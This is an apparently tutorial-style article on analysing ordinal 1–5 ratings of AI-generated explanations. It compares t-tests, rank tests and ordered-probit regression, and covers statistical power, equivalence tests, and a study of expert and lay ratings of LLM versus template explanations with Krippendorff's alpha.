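System A has the higher average rating even though system B has the higher underlying mean. With 100 independent ratings of each, a t-test would typically give a t of about 2.2, just significant in favor of A.

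The conflict arises because the scale stops at 5. Under the model, 39% of B's judgements lie above 5.5, compared with 16% of A's, and raters can only record them as 5s. B's bad explanations still lower its average in full, while its best ones count no more than a 5. Changing only B's mean produces the other two errors. With μ at 4.5, the same as A's, B would average 3.83, and a t-test on enough ratings would raise a false alarm. With μ at 5.6, B would average 4.31, and a t-test would miss a difference of more than a point.

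A language model could plausibly behave like system B, for instance if a change improves most explanations but adds invented facts to a few. A developer would then want to know which system is better, but the ordinal model's answer depends on underlying judgements that nobody recorded. Suppose that no explanation can be better than 5.5 or worse than 0.5, so that every judgement outside those limits moves to the nearest limit. None of these judgements crosses a threshold, so every rating in the table stays the same, but the underlying means become 4.42 for A and 4.16 for B, which puts A ahead again. Ratings on this scale could not show which version is right, however many were collected.

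The model can even give a higher underlying mean to a system that did worse at every step of the scale. If one system has a μ of 5 and a σ of 1, and another has a μ of 5.5 and a σ of 3, the first gets 5s in 69% of its ratings and the second in 63%. The first also has a smaller share of ratings at or below each of the lower steps. Few developers would pick the second system because its underlying mean is higher.

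Kruschke claims only that the ordered-probit model describes the ratings better than a normal curve over the numbers 1 to 5, not that the model is correct. He also predicts that if the scale had more levels at the top, the film that divides opinion should get more of the extremely high ratings. Researchers could test this by adding levels, but a good fit to the existing five is not evidence for it.

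### Three analyses of two films

Kruschke prints the full counts for two of the films, so a reader can run every test on them:

| Film | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 110 | 63 | 52 | 89 | 209 | 3.43 |
| 15 | 71 | 43 | 92 | 147 | 190 | 3.63 |

An unpaired t-test gives p ≈ 0.03 in favor of film 15, while the rank-sum test gives p ≈ 0.26. In Kruschke's ordered-probit analysis, the films have nearly the same underlying mean, but film 9 has a much larger standard deviation.

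A reader can come close to his result by hand. Film 9 got one star in 21.0% of its ratings and fewer than five stars in 60.0%. On a standard normal scale, those shares correspond to −0.805 and 0.254, which are 1.06 apart. The outer thresholds, 1.5 and 4.5, are 3 points apart, so σ is 3/1.06, or 2.8. That makes μ 4.5 − 0.254 × 2.8, or 3.8. The same steps for film 15 give a σ of 2.0 and a μ of 3.7.

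The three analyses differ because they compare different quantities. The t-test compares average star ratings, and film 9's 110 one-star ratings lower its average substantially. The rank-sum test in effect draws one rating of each film at random and compares the two. Film 15's rating is higher in 40% of these draws, lower in 36% and tied in the rest. The ordered-probit model estimates the center of the underlying opinions and attributes the extra one-star and five-star ratings to a wider spread.

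### The case for averaging

Kruschke calls the t-test's result for these films misleading. It is misleading about the underlying means, but film 15 did get the higher average rating. Much of the dispute over ordinal data is about whether researchers should want to know the underlying means or the average ratings.

Defenders of the t-test often stress its robustness, and *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2010 article by Norman as an example. Norman reviewed studies going back to the 1930s and concluded that t-tests and related methods work well even when samples are small, data are not normal or ratings come from Likert scales. He thinks critics who reject a study on those grounds are mistaken. Derrick and White simulated five-point ratings with no difference between the two sets and found that the paired t-test rarely exceeded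 its nominal rate of false alarms, which fits Norman's conclusion. Their result is compatible with Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms, which arise when the underlying means are equal but the spreads are not, because the average ratings do differ in that case.

The blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* gives a better argument for testing the average than robustness, which doesn't by itself show that the average is worth testing. Under mild mathematical conditions, any rule that consistently orders all possible sets of ratings is equivalent to giving each set a single number. The average is such a number, and researchers can estimate differences in averages without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. Averaging also makes explicit how much a good rating offsets a bad one. If a 1 means "dangerously wrong", a researcher can score it as −5 instead and explain why.

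Readers can use the same idea to check how much a result depends on equal steps. Each step adds to the average in proportion to the share of ratings above it. Compared with film 9, film 15 has 8.0 percentage points more of its ratings above one star, 12.1 more above two, 5.1 more above three and 5.0 fewer above four. Film 15 therefore has the higher average unless the step from four to five stars is worth more than about five times as much as each of the other steps. For systems A and B, the top step would have to be worth more than eight times as much. Someone who loves brilliant explanations and doesn't mind bad ones might value it that highly, but most people who rely on explanations would not.

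The weakness of averaging is that the result depends on the scores 1 to 5, which researchers seldom choose deliberately. If a paper reports only a mean gain of 0.3 points, readers can't tell where on the scale the ratings changed, so they can't recalculate the gain with different scores.

### The case for ranks

Rank tests appeal to researchers who don't want to assign numbers to the steps of a rating scale. The rank-sum test gives the same p-value whether the categories are 1 to 5, A to E or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. Its result can also be expressed as the chance that a random explanation from one system gets a higher rating than a random explanation from the other. Schnuerch and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison in which Nanna and Sawilowsky found that the rank-sum test did better than the t-test on Likert data, both at avoiding false alarms and at detecting real differences.

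The choice is harder for paired ratings. The signed-rank test ranks the sizes of differences, so Syiem and Velloso class it with the t-test as a method that assumes metric data. The sign test avoids this problem but discards more information.

Ignoring distances has a cost even when the ratings are unpaired. Suppose three systems each explain five items and get these ratings:

| System | Ratings | Mean |
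|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.2 |
| Z | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2.8 |

Comparing every rating of one system with every rating of another gives 25 comparisons per pair. X beats Y in 15 of them, Y beats Z in 16, and Z beats X in 15. With enough ratings in these proportions, all three rank-sum tests would be significant, and a developer could not use them to pick the best system. The averages do put the systems in order. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* objects to rank tests partly for this reason. When a change helps some cases and harms others, a rank test still favors one side, even though no one has decided how to weigh the gains against the losses.

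### The case for ordinal regression

Advocates of ordinal regression argue that it uses the order of the categories without inventing distances between them. It also extends to designs that simple rank tests can't handle. With random effects for raters and items, the ordered-probit model becomes

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β × T − rater − item)

where β is the treatment effect in standard deviations of the underlying scale. T and the rater and item terms work as in the mixed-effects model for the mortgage ratings, and the rater and item terms can again include random slopes.

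This version of the formula has no σ because it sets the standard deviation to 1 for both systems, as most software does by default. Equal standard deviations rule out reversals like the one between A and B, because a higher μ then lowers the share of ratings at or below every step, which can only raise the average. Ordinal regression can therefore reverse the order of the averages by a large margin only if researchers let σ vary, which is also when its results depend most on the unseen ends of the distribution.

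When the spreads are equal, the argument is mostly about statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) fitted ordered-probit models to real ratings of machine-written text and used the results to simulate new studies. Each simulated study compared two systems on 50, 100 or 500 texts, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 25 texts per participant. The true difference ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They ran 100 studies for each combination and analyzed them with both ordinal and linear mixed-effects models. The ordinal model detected the difference more often in every setting, most clearly when ratings varied a lot or the difference was small. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

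In most studies, averaging the ratings probably wastes less of the experts' time than the half that this result suggests. Howcroft and Rieser generated their ratings from an ordered-probit model, which favours the ordinal analysis because its assumptions are exactly right. All the simulated settings they describe include a real difference, so they don't show whether the ordinal model also gives more false alarms. It might, because the ordinal package calculates p-values from a normal curve, which tends to make them too low when there are few raters. For the linear model, Howcroft and Rieser used a correction for limited degrees of freedom.

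A simple case suggests how little a t-test can lose. Suppose a change slightly raises the underlying mean of system A and leaves its standard deviation at 1. To detect this change, the ordered-probit model in effect scores the five categories as −3.28, −2.32, −1.38, −0.46 and 0.80. These scores are almost evenly spaced, and their squared correlation with the numbers 1 to 5 is 0.99, so for small differences a t-test would need only about 1% more independent ratings than the best possible analysis. Howcroft and Rieser's much larger gap probably comes from other features of their simulations, such as uneven thresholds, the random effects or the p-values.

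Syiem and Velloso make the most recent case for ordinal regression, aimed at researchers in human–computer interaction. They searched the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference, for papers that mentioned questionnaires or Likert scales. From 558 results they drew 100 at random and kept 94. Of the 527 tests of ordinal data that they could classify, 319 assumed equal steps. Of those 319, 154 were "non-parametric" tests, which many people choose precisely to avoid such assumptions, and 61 of these were signed-rank tests. Some researchers used the signed-rank test to follow up a test that doesn't assume equal steps. Only ten analyses used the kind of ordinal regression that Syiem and Velloso recommend.

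The survey shows that the field has no settled practice, but the accompanying reanalysis of a published experiment gives little sign that current practices lead to wrong conclusions. The original researchers compared four ways of learning to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, and asked participants how useful the training was and how demanding they found it. Analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to several groups, found no significant differences. Ordinal regression also found none in usefulness, but on the nine scales for demands it found that people who had watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than people who had practiced the task.

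These two results are weak evidence that the original analysis missed something. Nine scales with three comparisons each make 27 tests, and even if the training made no difference, one or two p-values would fall below 0.05 on average. The original analysis also tested all four groups at once, while each new p-value compares one pair. Syiem and Velloso describe the disagreement between the two models on physical demand as minor.

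Ordinal regression also assumes that a change shifts judgements by the same amount along the whole scale, which a small expert study can't easily check. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give a counterexample from a US survey on government funding for stem-cell research. Religious liberals were much more inclined than religious moderates to answer "definitely fund" rather than "probably fund", but the two groups differed little in their choices between the lower categories. A new language model might turn many 4s into 5s without removing any 1s, and a single β would not capture that difference. Estimating all the thresholds also requires ratings in every category, and three experts who review ten explanations each may never give a 1.

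### When the choice matters

Bürkner and Vuorre argue that researchers often can't know whether a t-test is good enough until they have fitted an ordinal regression, and that they might as well report the regression then. A quicker check for comparing two systems needs only the counts of each rating. If one system has a smaller share of ratings at or below each step of the scale, except the top one, it has the higher average however the steps are spaced. It also comes out ahead in the rank-sum test and in an ordinal regression with equal spreads. Economists call this pattern stochastic dominance, and Schnuerch and colleagues recommend testing for it before comparing averages or ranks.

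The methods can agree closely, as the full counts from the stem-cell survey show. At every step from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund", religious fundamentalists have the largest share of answers at or below it and liberals the smallest. Bürkner and Vuorre's ordinal regression puts liberals 0.31 standard deviations above moderates and fundamentalists 0.24 below. Treating the four answers as the numbers 1 to 4 gives 0.26 above and 0.24 below, and t-tests on both differences give p-values under 0.01. With 829 respondents and consistent differences, changing the test would not change the conclusion.

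The 12 invented pairs of ratings used earlier to explain the tests pass the same check, so the new explanations' lead doesn't depend on the spacing. The tests gave conflicting significance results mainly because the sample is tiny.

The choice starts to matter when the shares cross, as when system B has more 5s than system A but also more 1s. The same is true of film 9 compared with film 15. Schnuerch and colleagues invent a similar example, in which 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they are sad. More Marines than students are never sad, but more are also always sad. A t-test and a rank-sum test both indicate that the students are sadder, and neither reveals the larger share of Marines who are always sad and may most need help.

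Small studies can produce a crossing by chance. Even with more than 500 ratings per film, the difference between film 9's five-star share of 40% and film 15's 35% has a p-value of about 0.09. Schnuerch and colleagues offer a method for weighing the evidence for four possibilities: identical distributions, a constant shift, dominance without a constant shift, and a pattern with no consistent order. A few dozen expert ratings will seldom be enough to distinguish clearly between these. But if a new system gets more 5s and more 1s, researchers can report that and examine the explanations that got the 1s. This will usually help a developer more than a third test would.

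This check requires five counts per system for each criterion. Without those counts, readers of the mortgage study can't tell whether any of the fine-tuned model's explanations got a 1.

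## How many ratings a small improvement needs: 117 published comparisons

Whichever test researchers use, a study with few ratings has little power to detect a small improvement. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example in which 65% of people prefer the second of two dialogue systems. A study of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of detecting that preference, while a study of 25 has about a 30% chance. Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%.

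Card and colleagues wanted to know how much statistical power published evaluations had. They collected papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology, in which people had rated machine-written text on short scales. They took 117 comparisons between a new model and its best baseline from 41 papers, and converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the experiments were small, with 69% using 100 items or fewer and 57% collecting three ratings per item. The papers didn't report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, the number of raters for 28% or the number of items for 7%.

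To estimate power, they also needed to know how much ratings vary, which papers rarely report. They fitted mixed-effects models to several large sets of ratings, used the results to choose a low-variance and a high-variance setting, and simulated 200 studies for each combination of raters, items and true difference. Even with low variance, a study of 100 items needed at least ten ratings per item to have enough power to detect a difference of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or 0.2 points on a 1–5 scale. With high variance, which was typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items were enough only for differences of at least 0.2, or 0.8 points on the 1–5 scale.

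Based on a rough calculation from the published variances, three raters who each score 100 items from both models in the high-variance setting would have about an 11% chance of detecting the smaller difference, 0.05. As in the emoji study, the main problem is too few raters. An 80% chance with the same 100 items would require about 110 raters.

These estimates may be too pessimistic for expert studies, because experts with shared training may vary less than the crowd workers in many such datasets. But they are too optimistic in another respect, because the simulations counted a result as significant if t exceeded 1.96, which is too low a cut-off when only three raters represent all possible raters.

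### Practice since 2019

Later surveys show little improvement. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, checked 66 papers for 29 practices related to better evaluation, and found that papers followed them 27% of the time on average. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts. Their figures can be set beside those for 2019:

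| | EMNLP 2019 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items missing | 7% | 15% |
| Number of raters missing | 28% | 23% |
| Any significance test (2019) or statistical measure (2024–25) | 24% | 9% |
| Power analysis | one paper | none |
| Most common number of raters | 3 | 3 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because Mei and colleagues included evaluations that don't compare two systems. Significance tests are less useful for those evaluations, so the drop from 24% to 9% may not be a real decline. Mei and colleagues' coders also agreed with the reference answers on only 81% of yes-or-no questions. But they found that the typical paper covered only 7 of 20 points, even though they gave credit for any information on a point, however little.

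A few recent studies do consider statistical power. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) includes a power analysis for a study in which nine people from each of ten countries rated answers from 0 to 4. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), on legal texts, reports a power of only 0.33 for comparing its two best automatic measures of quality. Few papers report power this low, but readers need the figure to see that a null result would have meant little.

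Many researchers now use language models as judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share with LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. LLM ratings are cheap, so sample size is no longer a problem, but only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the LLM's judgements against people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a compromise in which an LLM rates every item and people rate a subsample. Her method calculates how many human ratings are needed for a given statistical power, and assigns more of them to the kinds of items where the LLM predicts people's ratings poorly.

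### The sample-size formula

For paired ratings, a researcher can estimate the required sample with one line of arithmetic. A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed mean difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them exceed a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of studies to get past the cut-off, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With n independent pairs, the standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If δ is the true difference, then δ = 2.8 × σ/√n, and solving for n gives

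n ≈ 7.84 × σ²/δ²

| True difference (points) | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 502 | 784 | 1,764 |
| 0.2 | 126 | 196 | 441 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 32 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of pairs needed. The numbers in the table are for independent pairs, so clustering by rater or item raises all of them. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of pairs because it uses the normal curve instead of the t distribution. For a difference of 0.212 standard deviations, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives 176 pairs, while the formula gives 174. The error is larger in the bottom row, where the samples are tiny.

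The value of σ has to come from a pilot or an earlier study. If the ratings of each system have a standard deviation of 1 and the two ratings of an item correlate at 0.5, σ is also 1. If the two ratings don't correlate, σ is 1.41 and the required number of pairs doubles, to 392 for a difference of 0.2 points.

Small improvements also require many judgements when experts choose between two explanations. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses n ≈ 2.63/δ² judgements for 90% power, where δ is the winning system's share of choices minus 50%. A system that people prefer 56% of the time needs about 731 judgements, not counting ties. Lee also proves that no choice of prompts can reduce that number much if the difference between the systems is about equal across all kinds of prompts.

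Few teams can get 196 pairs of ratings from experts. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) accepts limited resources as a reason for a sample size, but asks researchers to consider which differences their study could detect. Rearranging the formula shows that the smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times its standard error. For the 12 invented pairs used earlier, that is 0.64 points. For risk relevance in the mortgage study, the published t-value implies a standard error of 0.41, so even without clustering the study could reliably detect only gains of about 1.1 points or more.

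Researchers sometimes calculate power after a study by entering the observed difference as if it were the true one. Card and colleagues advise against this because the resulting "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. For example, a result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts significant results. With 30 pairs and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.18, so an observed improvement must exceed 0.37 points to be significant. If the true improvement is 0.2, any study that finds a significant improvement has overstated it by more than 80%. A study that measured 0.2 would report no significant difference.

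van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this exaggeration gets worse as power falls. Their formula treats the standard error as known, and for a true difference of 0.2 points and σ = 1 it gives these averages:

| Pairs | Power | Average size of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 0.70 |
| 30 | 19% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 52% | 0.28 |
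| 196 | 80% | 0.23 |

With 30 pairs, a significant result is on average 2.3 times too large. Confidence intervals do not fully correct for this, because only about 87% of the 95% intervals around significant results would contain the true difference. At still lower power, a significant result may also be in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) quotes an example by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, where significant results exaggerate the effect almost tenfold and are in the wrong direction 24% of the time.

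An exaggerated estimate can make the next study too small. A team that finds a significant gain of 0.46 points in a pilot might enter it into the formula and plan a second study with 37 pairs. If the true gain is 0.2, that study has a power of only about 23%. When the result is not significant, the team may conclude that the improvement did not replicate, although the improvement is real and the pilot overestimated its size.

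It is hard to tell how much selective publication has affected published ratings. If researchers mostly publish significant results, small studies should report larger differences than big ones. In the 117 comparisons, the correlation between the number of items and the reported difference was slightly negative, as this predicts, but far from significant (p = 0.32).

van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking estimates towards zero. If earlier changes to similar systems had true effects that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the observed 0.46 would shrink to about 0.34. The amount depends on that 0.3, which few teams have enough past studies to estimate. Publishing every comparison, significant or not, needs no such assumption, because the exaggeration comes from selecting the significant ones.

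### Statistical significance and practical importance

Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 questions that patients had asked about bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. The language model GPT-4o and two physicians answered them. Then 189 patients each rated both answers to ten of the questions, without knowing who had written them. On a 1–5 scale, clarity averaged 4.8 for the model and 4.6 for the physicians (p < 0.0001).

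If every patient rated every answer they received, the study had 1,890 pairs of ratings. With σ = 1 and no clustering, that would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 points. The p-value for completeness was also below 0.0001, but the averages were 4.5 and 3.4, a difference more than five times as large as on the other criterion. Anyone who read only the p-values would think the model had the same advantage on both criteria.

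A difference of 0.2 could still matter, for instance if it came from one answer in twenty rising from 1 to 5. A clinic would also want to know about errors, which patients can't easily judge. A third specialist found that 13 of the model's answers and 9 of the physicians' needed correcting. One of the model's was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. For a clinic, that one answer probably matters more than a gain of 0.2 points in clarity.

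Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System*, made the opposite mistake. They trained a model to rank films for a user and explain the ranking, using examples that another language model had written. To check these examples, two team members wrote 30 by hand for comparison. Five peers then each rated ten handwritten and ten generated examples for persuasiveness, from 1 to 5. A t-test gave t = 1.24 and p = 0.22. From this, Wang and colleagues concluded that the generated data "aligns well with human expectations".

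The test does not support that conclusion. The paper gives no means, but if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the 50 ratings of each source imply a standard error of 0.2 and a difference of about 0.25 points. That is slightly larger than the highly significant difference in clarity in the bariatric study. The 90% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.58, so one source could easily be half a point better than the other. The same paper later reports a significant difference between two versions of the ranking model, but their explanations averaged 4.3 and 3.6, a much larger gap that even five raters can detect.

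This mistake is common in other fields too. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based only on a non-significant result.

### Equivalence tests

No study can prove that two systems are exactly equal, but a large enough one can show that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first fixes a margin, Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference is −Δ or lower and the other against the possibility that it is Δ or higher:

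t₁ = (d + Δ)/SE  and  t₂ = (d − Δ)/SE

Here d is the observed mean difference and SE is its standard error. If t₁ is high enough and t₂ low enough for both tests to be significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies between −Δ and Δ. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

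*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) applies this to a small model that adjusts sound settings on request. Listeners' ratings on a five-point scale differed by 0.115 points between this model and the larger GPT-4o mini, with a standard error of 0.069. The equivalence margin was 0.25 points. The first test gives 0.365/0.069 = 5.3 and the second −0.135/0.069 = −1.96, both beyond the cut-off of 1.645 in absolute value, and the 90% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.229. The two models are therefore equivalent within 0.25 points. With a margin of 0.2, the second test would have given −1.23 and the result would have been inconclusive.

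An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes:

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval not inside the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | There is a difference, and it may be large enough to matter |
| No significant difference | Any difference is too small to matter | Undetermined |

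The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* shows how sample size can move the same observed difference between these cells. With a margin of 0.5 points, a difference of 0.32 is undetermined with 15 people per group, but significant and too small to matter with 200 per group. If half a point were the right margin, the difference in clarity scores in the bariatric study would almost certainly also be significant and too small to matter.

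Showing equivalence takes a precise estimate as well as a small difference. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) used an equivalence margin of 0.2 points on 1–5 scales. Human-written and AI-assisted articles differed by 0.014 points in credibility and by 0.010 in readers' intentions for future reading. They passed the equivalence test for credibility but not for future reading, where the standard error was twice as large.

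Equivalence tests need slightly more data than ordinary tests. By Lakens's formula, showing equivalence within 0.2 points with 80% power takes about 215 independent pairs if σ = 1 and the true difference is zero, and more if there is a true difference. For unpaired ratings with a standard deviation of 1, as assumed above for the recommender study, it takes 429 ratings of each source, whereas Wang and colleagues had 50.

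### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and researchers often choose it badly. The review *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025) found that many psychology studies gave no proper justification for their smallest effect of interest, and that in some the researchers chose it after collecting the data. A researcher who has seen the confidence interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins set after seeing the data, but calls them "exclusion bounds" because they show which differences the data rule out but don't establish whether smaller differences matter.

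One common method bases the margin on the spread of the ratings. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set its margin at 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the usual disagreement between raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7, so readers can apply a different one. But the spread doesn't measure how much a difference matters to users. Under this method, a more erratic panel gets a wider margin, which makes no sense if users' needs are the same.

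When researchers have no better basis for choosing an equivalence margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference their resources allow them to detect. This is at least transparent, but it gives smaller studies wider margins. With 30 pairs and σ = 1, the margin would be 0.53 points, and researchers could declare two systems equivalent when one was noticeably better.

*Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect*, by Anvari and Lakens, develops a method for mood ratings that bases the margin on the smallest difference people notice. For explanations, experts would rate both in each pair on the usual scale and also say whether one was about the same as the other, slightly better or much better. The margin would be the average difference in ratings for the "slightly better" pairs. Experts may not care about every difference they notice, though, and for factual errors, the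 difference that matters may be too small to show up on a five-point scale.

Researchers can also ask experts directly for their smallest effect of interest. When Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers suitable background material, most could name one. Loan officers or doctors could do the same before a rating study begins, preferably while looking at sample explanations, since a difference of 0.2 points is hard to judge without examples.

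A developer can often base the margin on the decision to be made. If a new model costs more, the test should be against the smallest gain worth paying for instead of zero. With σ = 1, showing that an improvement exceeds 0.2 points when it is really 0.5 takes about 88 pairs, compared with 32 to show that it exceeds zero. If the new model is cheaper, it only has to be not much worse, so a non-inferiority test, which is the lower half of an equivalence test, is enough. Ruling out a loss of 0.2 points takes about 155 pairs if the two models are equally good.

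## AI experts and laypeople rate template and LLM explanations

The sample-size formula treats disagreement between raters as noise that more ratings will average out. That works if the raters judge the same thing and make random errors, but if they apply different standards, the average depends on who is on the panel. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, when they asked AI experts and laypeople to rate explanations of an AI model's predictions. The two groups seemed to disagree about which explanations were accurate, and raters within each group barely agreed with one another.

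The study built on an earlier chat system that explained predictions about loan approval and diabetes risk. Users typed questions, and the system answered by filling in fixed templates. Feustel and colleagues took 20 dialogues from this system, five for each of four types of explanation. Feature importance explanations use a bar chart to show how much each input contributed to the prediction, as calculated by a method called SHAP. Counterfactuals describe small changes to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. The third type presents similar cases, and the fourth gives arguments from domain knowledge.

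For each dialogue, a GPT model received the prediction, the original explanation, the conversation so far and the user's question, with instructions to use nothing else. (The paper names the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.) Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople then rated its answer and the template's answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

| Criterion | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | p | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: LLM | p |
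|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | <0.01 | 2.96 | 4.33 | <0.01 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | <0.01 | 3.29 | 4.26 | <0.01 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | <0.01 | 2.49 | 3.94 | <0.01 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | <0.01 | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |

Both the experts and the laypeople found the LLM's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Some of that advantage may come from wording, since Feustel and colleagues admit that the templates were sometimes technical and unpolished. The experts preferred the templates for factual correctness, while the laypeople's judgments of the two did not differ significantly.

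Raters judging "factual correctness" had to treat any claim that wasn't in the supplied material as incorrect, however plausible it was. A true remark about blood sugar would count as an error if the source text didn't contain it. This definition favors templates built from that material, which can hardly fail the test, over LLMs, which can fail it by adding a helpful aside.

### Where the experts found errors

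The averages for factual correctness differ greatly between types of explanation:

| Type | Expert ratings per system | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | p | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: LLM | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 39–40 | 4.49 | 3.68 | <0.01 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 0.10 |
| Similar cases | 40 | 4.60 | 4.20 | 0.013 | 3.17 | 3.80 | 0.13 |
| Domain knowledge | 25 | 4.52 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 4.09 | 4.29 | 0.68 |
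| Feature importance (SHAP) | 20 | 4.55 | 2.35 | <0.01 | 3.91 | 3.29 | 0.09 |

The SHAP answers received about a sixth of the expert ratings but account for half of the experts' overall gap. Without them, the gap shrinks from 0.72 points to 0.44.

Feustel and colleagues attribute the low SHAP scores to the bar charts. To help lay users, they had flipped the value axis so that, for example, positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention instead, for instance by treating blue bars as negative. A loan applicant who got an answer with the direction reversed would read that a strength was a weakness. When the model only had to rephrase text, as with domain knowledge, the experts found it as accurate as the template.

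Little evidence supports the SHAP result, though its cause is plausible. The charts failed to display for participants and other ratings went missing, so Feustel and colleagues brought in extra raters for particular types of explanation, ending with four expert ratings for each of five SHAP answers. With the dialogue as the unit of analysis, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625 even if the template won all five. A developer should still act on a 2.2-point gap with a plausible cause, most obviously by changing how the prompt describes the chart. Taken alone, the overall average of 3.82 would suggest a mild, general problem with accuracy.

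### Krippendorff's alpha

To measure inter-rater agreement, Feustel and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). Systematic disagreement makes it negative. Alpha suits studies like this one because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

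In the version for numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same explanation. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole dataset, whichever explanations they belong to. In this invented example, two experts rate two sets of six explanations:

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
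|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, expert A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed set, expert B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Good set, expert A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Good set, expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In both sets, the experts differ by one point on explanations 2 and 5 and agree on the other four, so the observed disagreement is 2/6, or 0.33. The 12 scores in the mixed set form 66 possible pairs, whose squared differences total 272, so the expected disagreement is 272/66 = 4.12 and alpha is 1 − 0.33/4.12 = 0.92. In the good set, only 20 of the 66 pairs consist of a 4 and a 5, and the rest consist of two identical scores. The expected disagreement is 20/66 = 0.30, and alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.30 = −0.10.

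The same two disagreements thus give nearly perfect agreement in one set and slightly worse than chance agreement in the other. The second result is a ceiling effect. When most scores are at the top of the scale, two raters would often match by chance, so their matches do little to raise alpha. A low alpha in such a case could mean that both experts recognized six excellent explanations, or that they give 5s to nearly everything. The good set alone can't distinguish these, but researchers could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong explanations.

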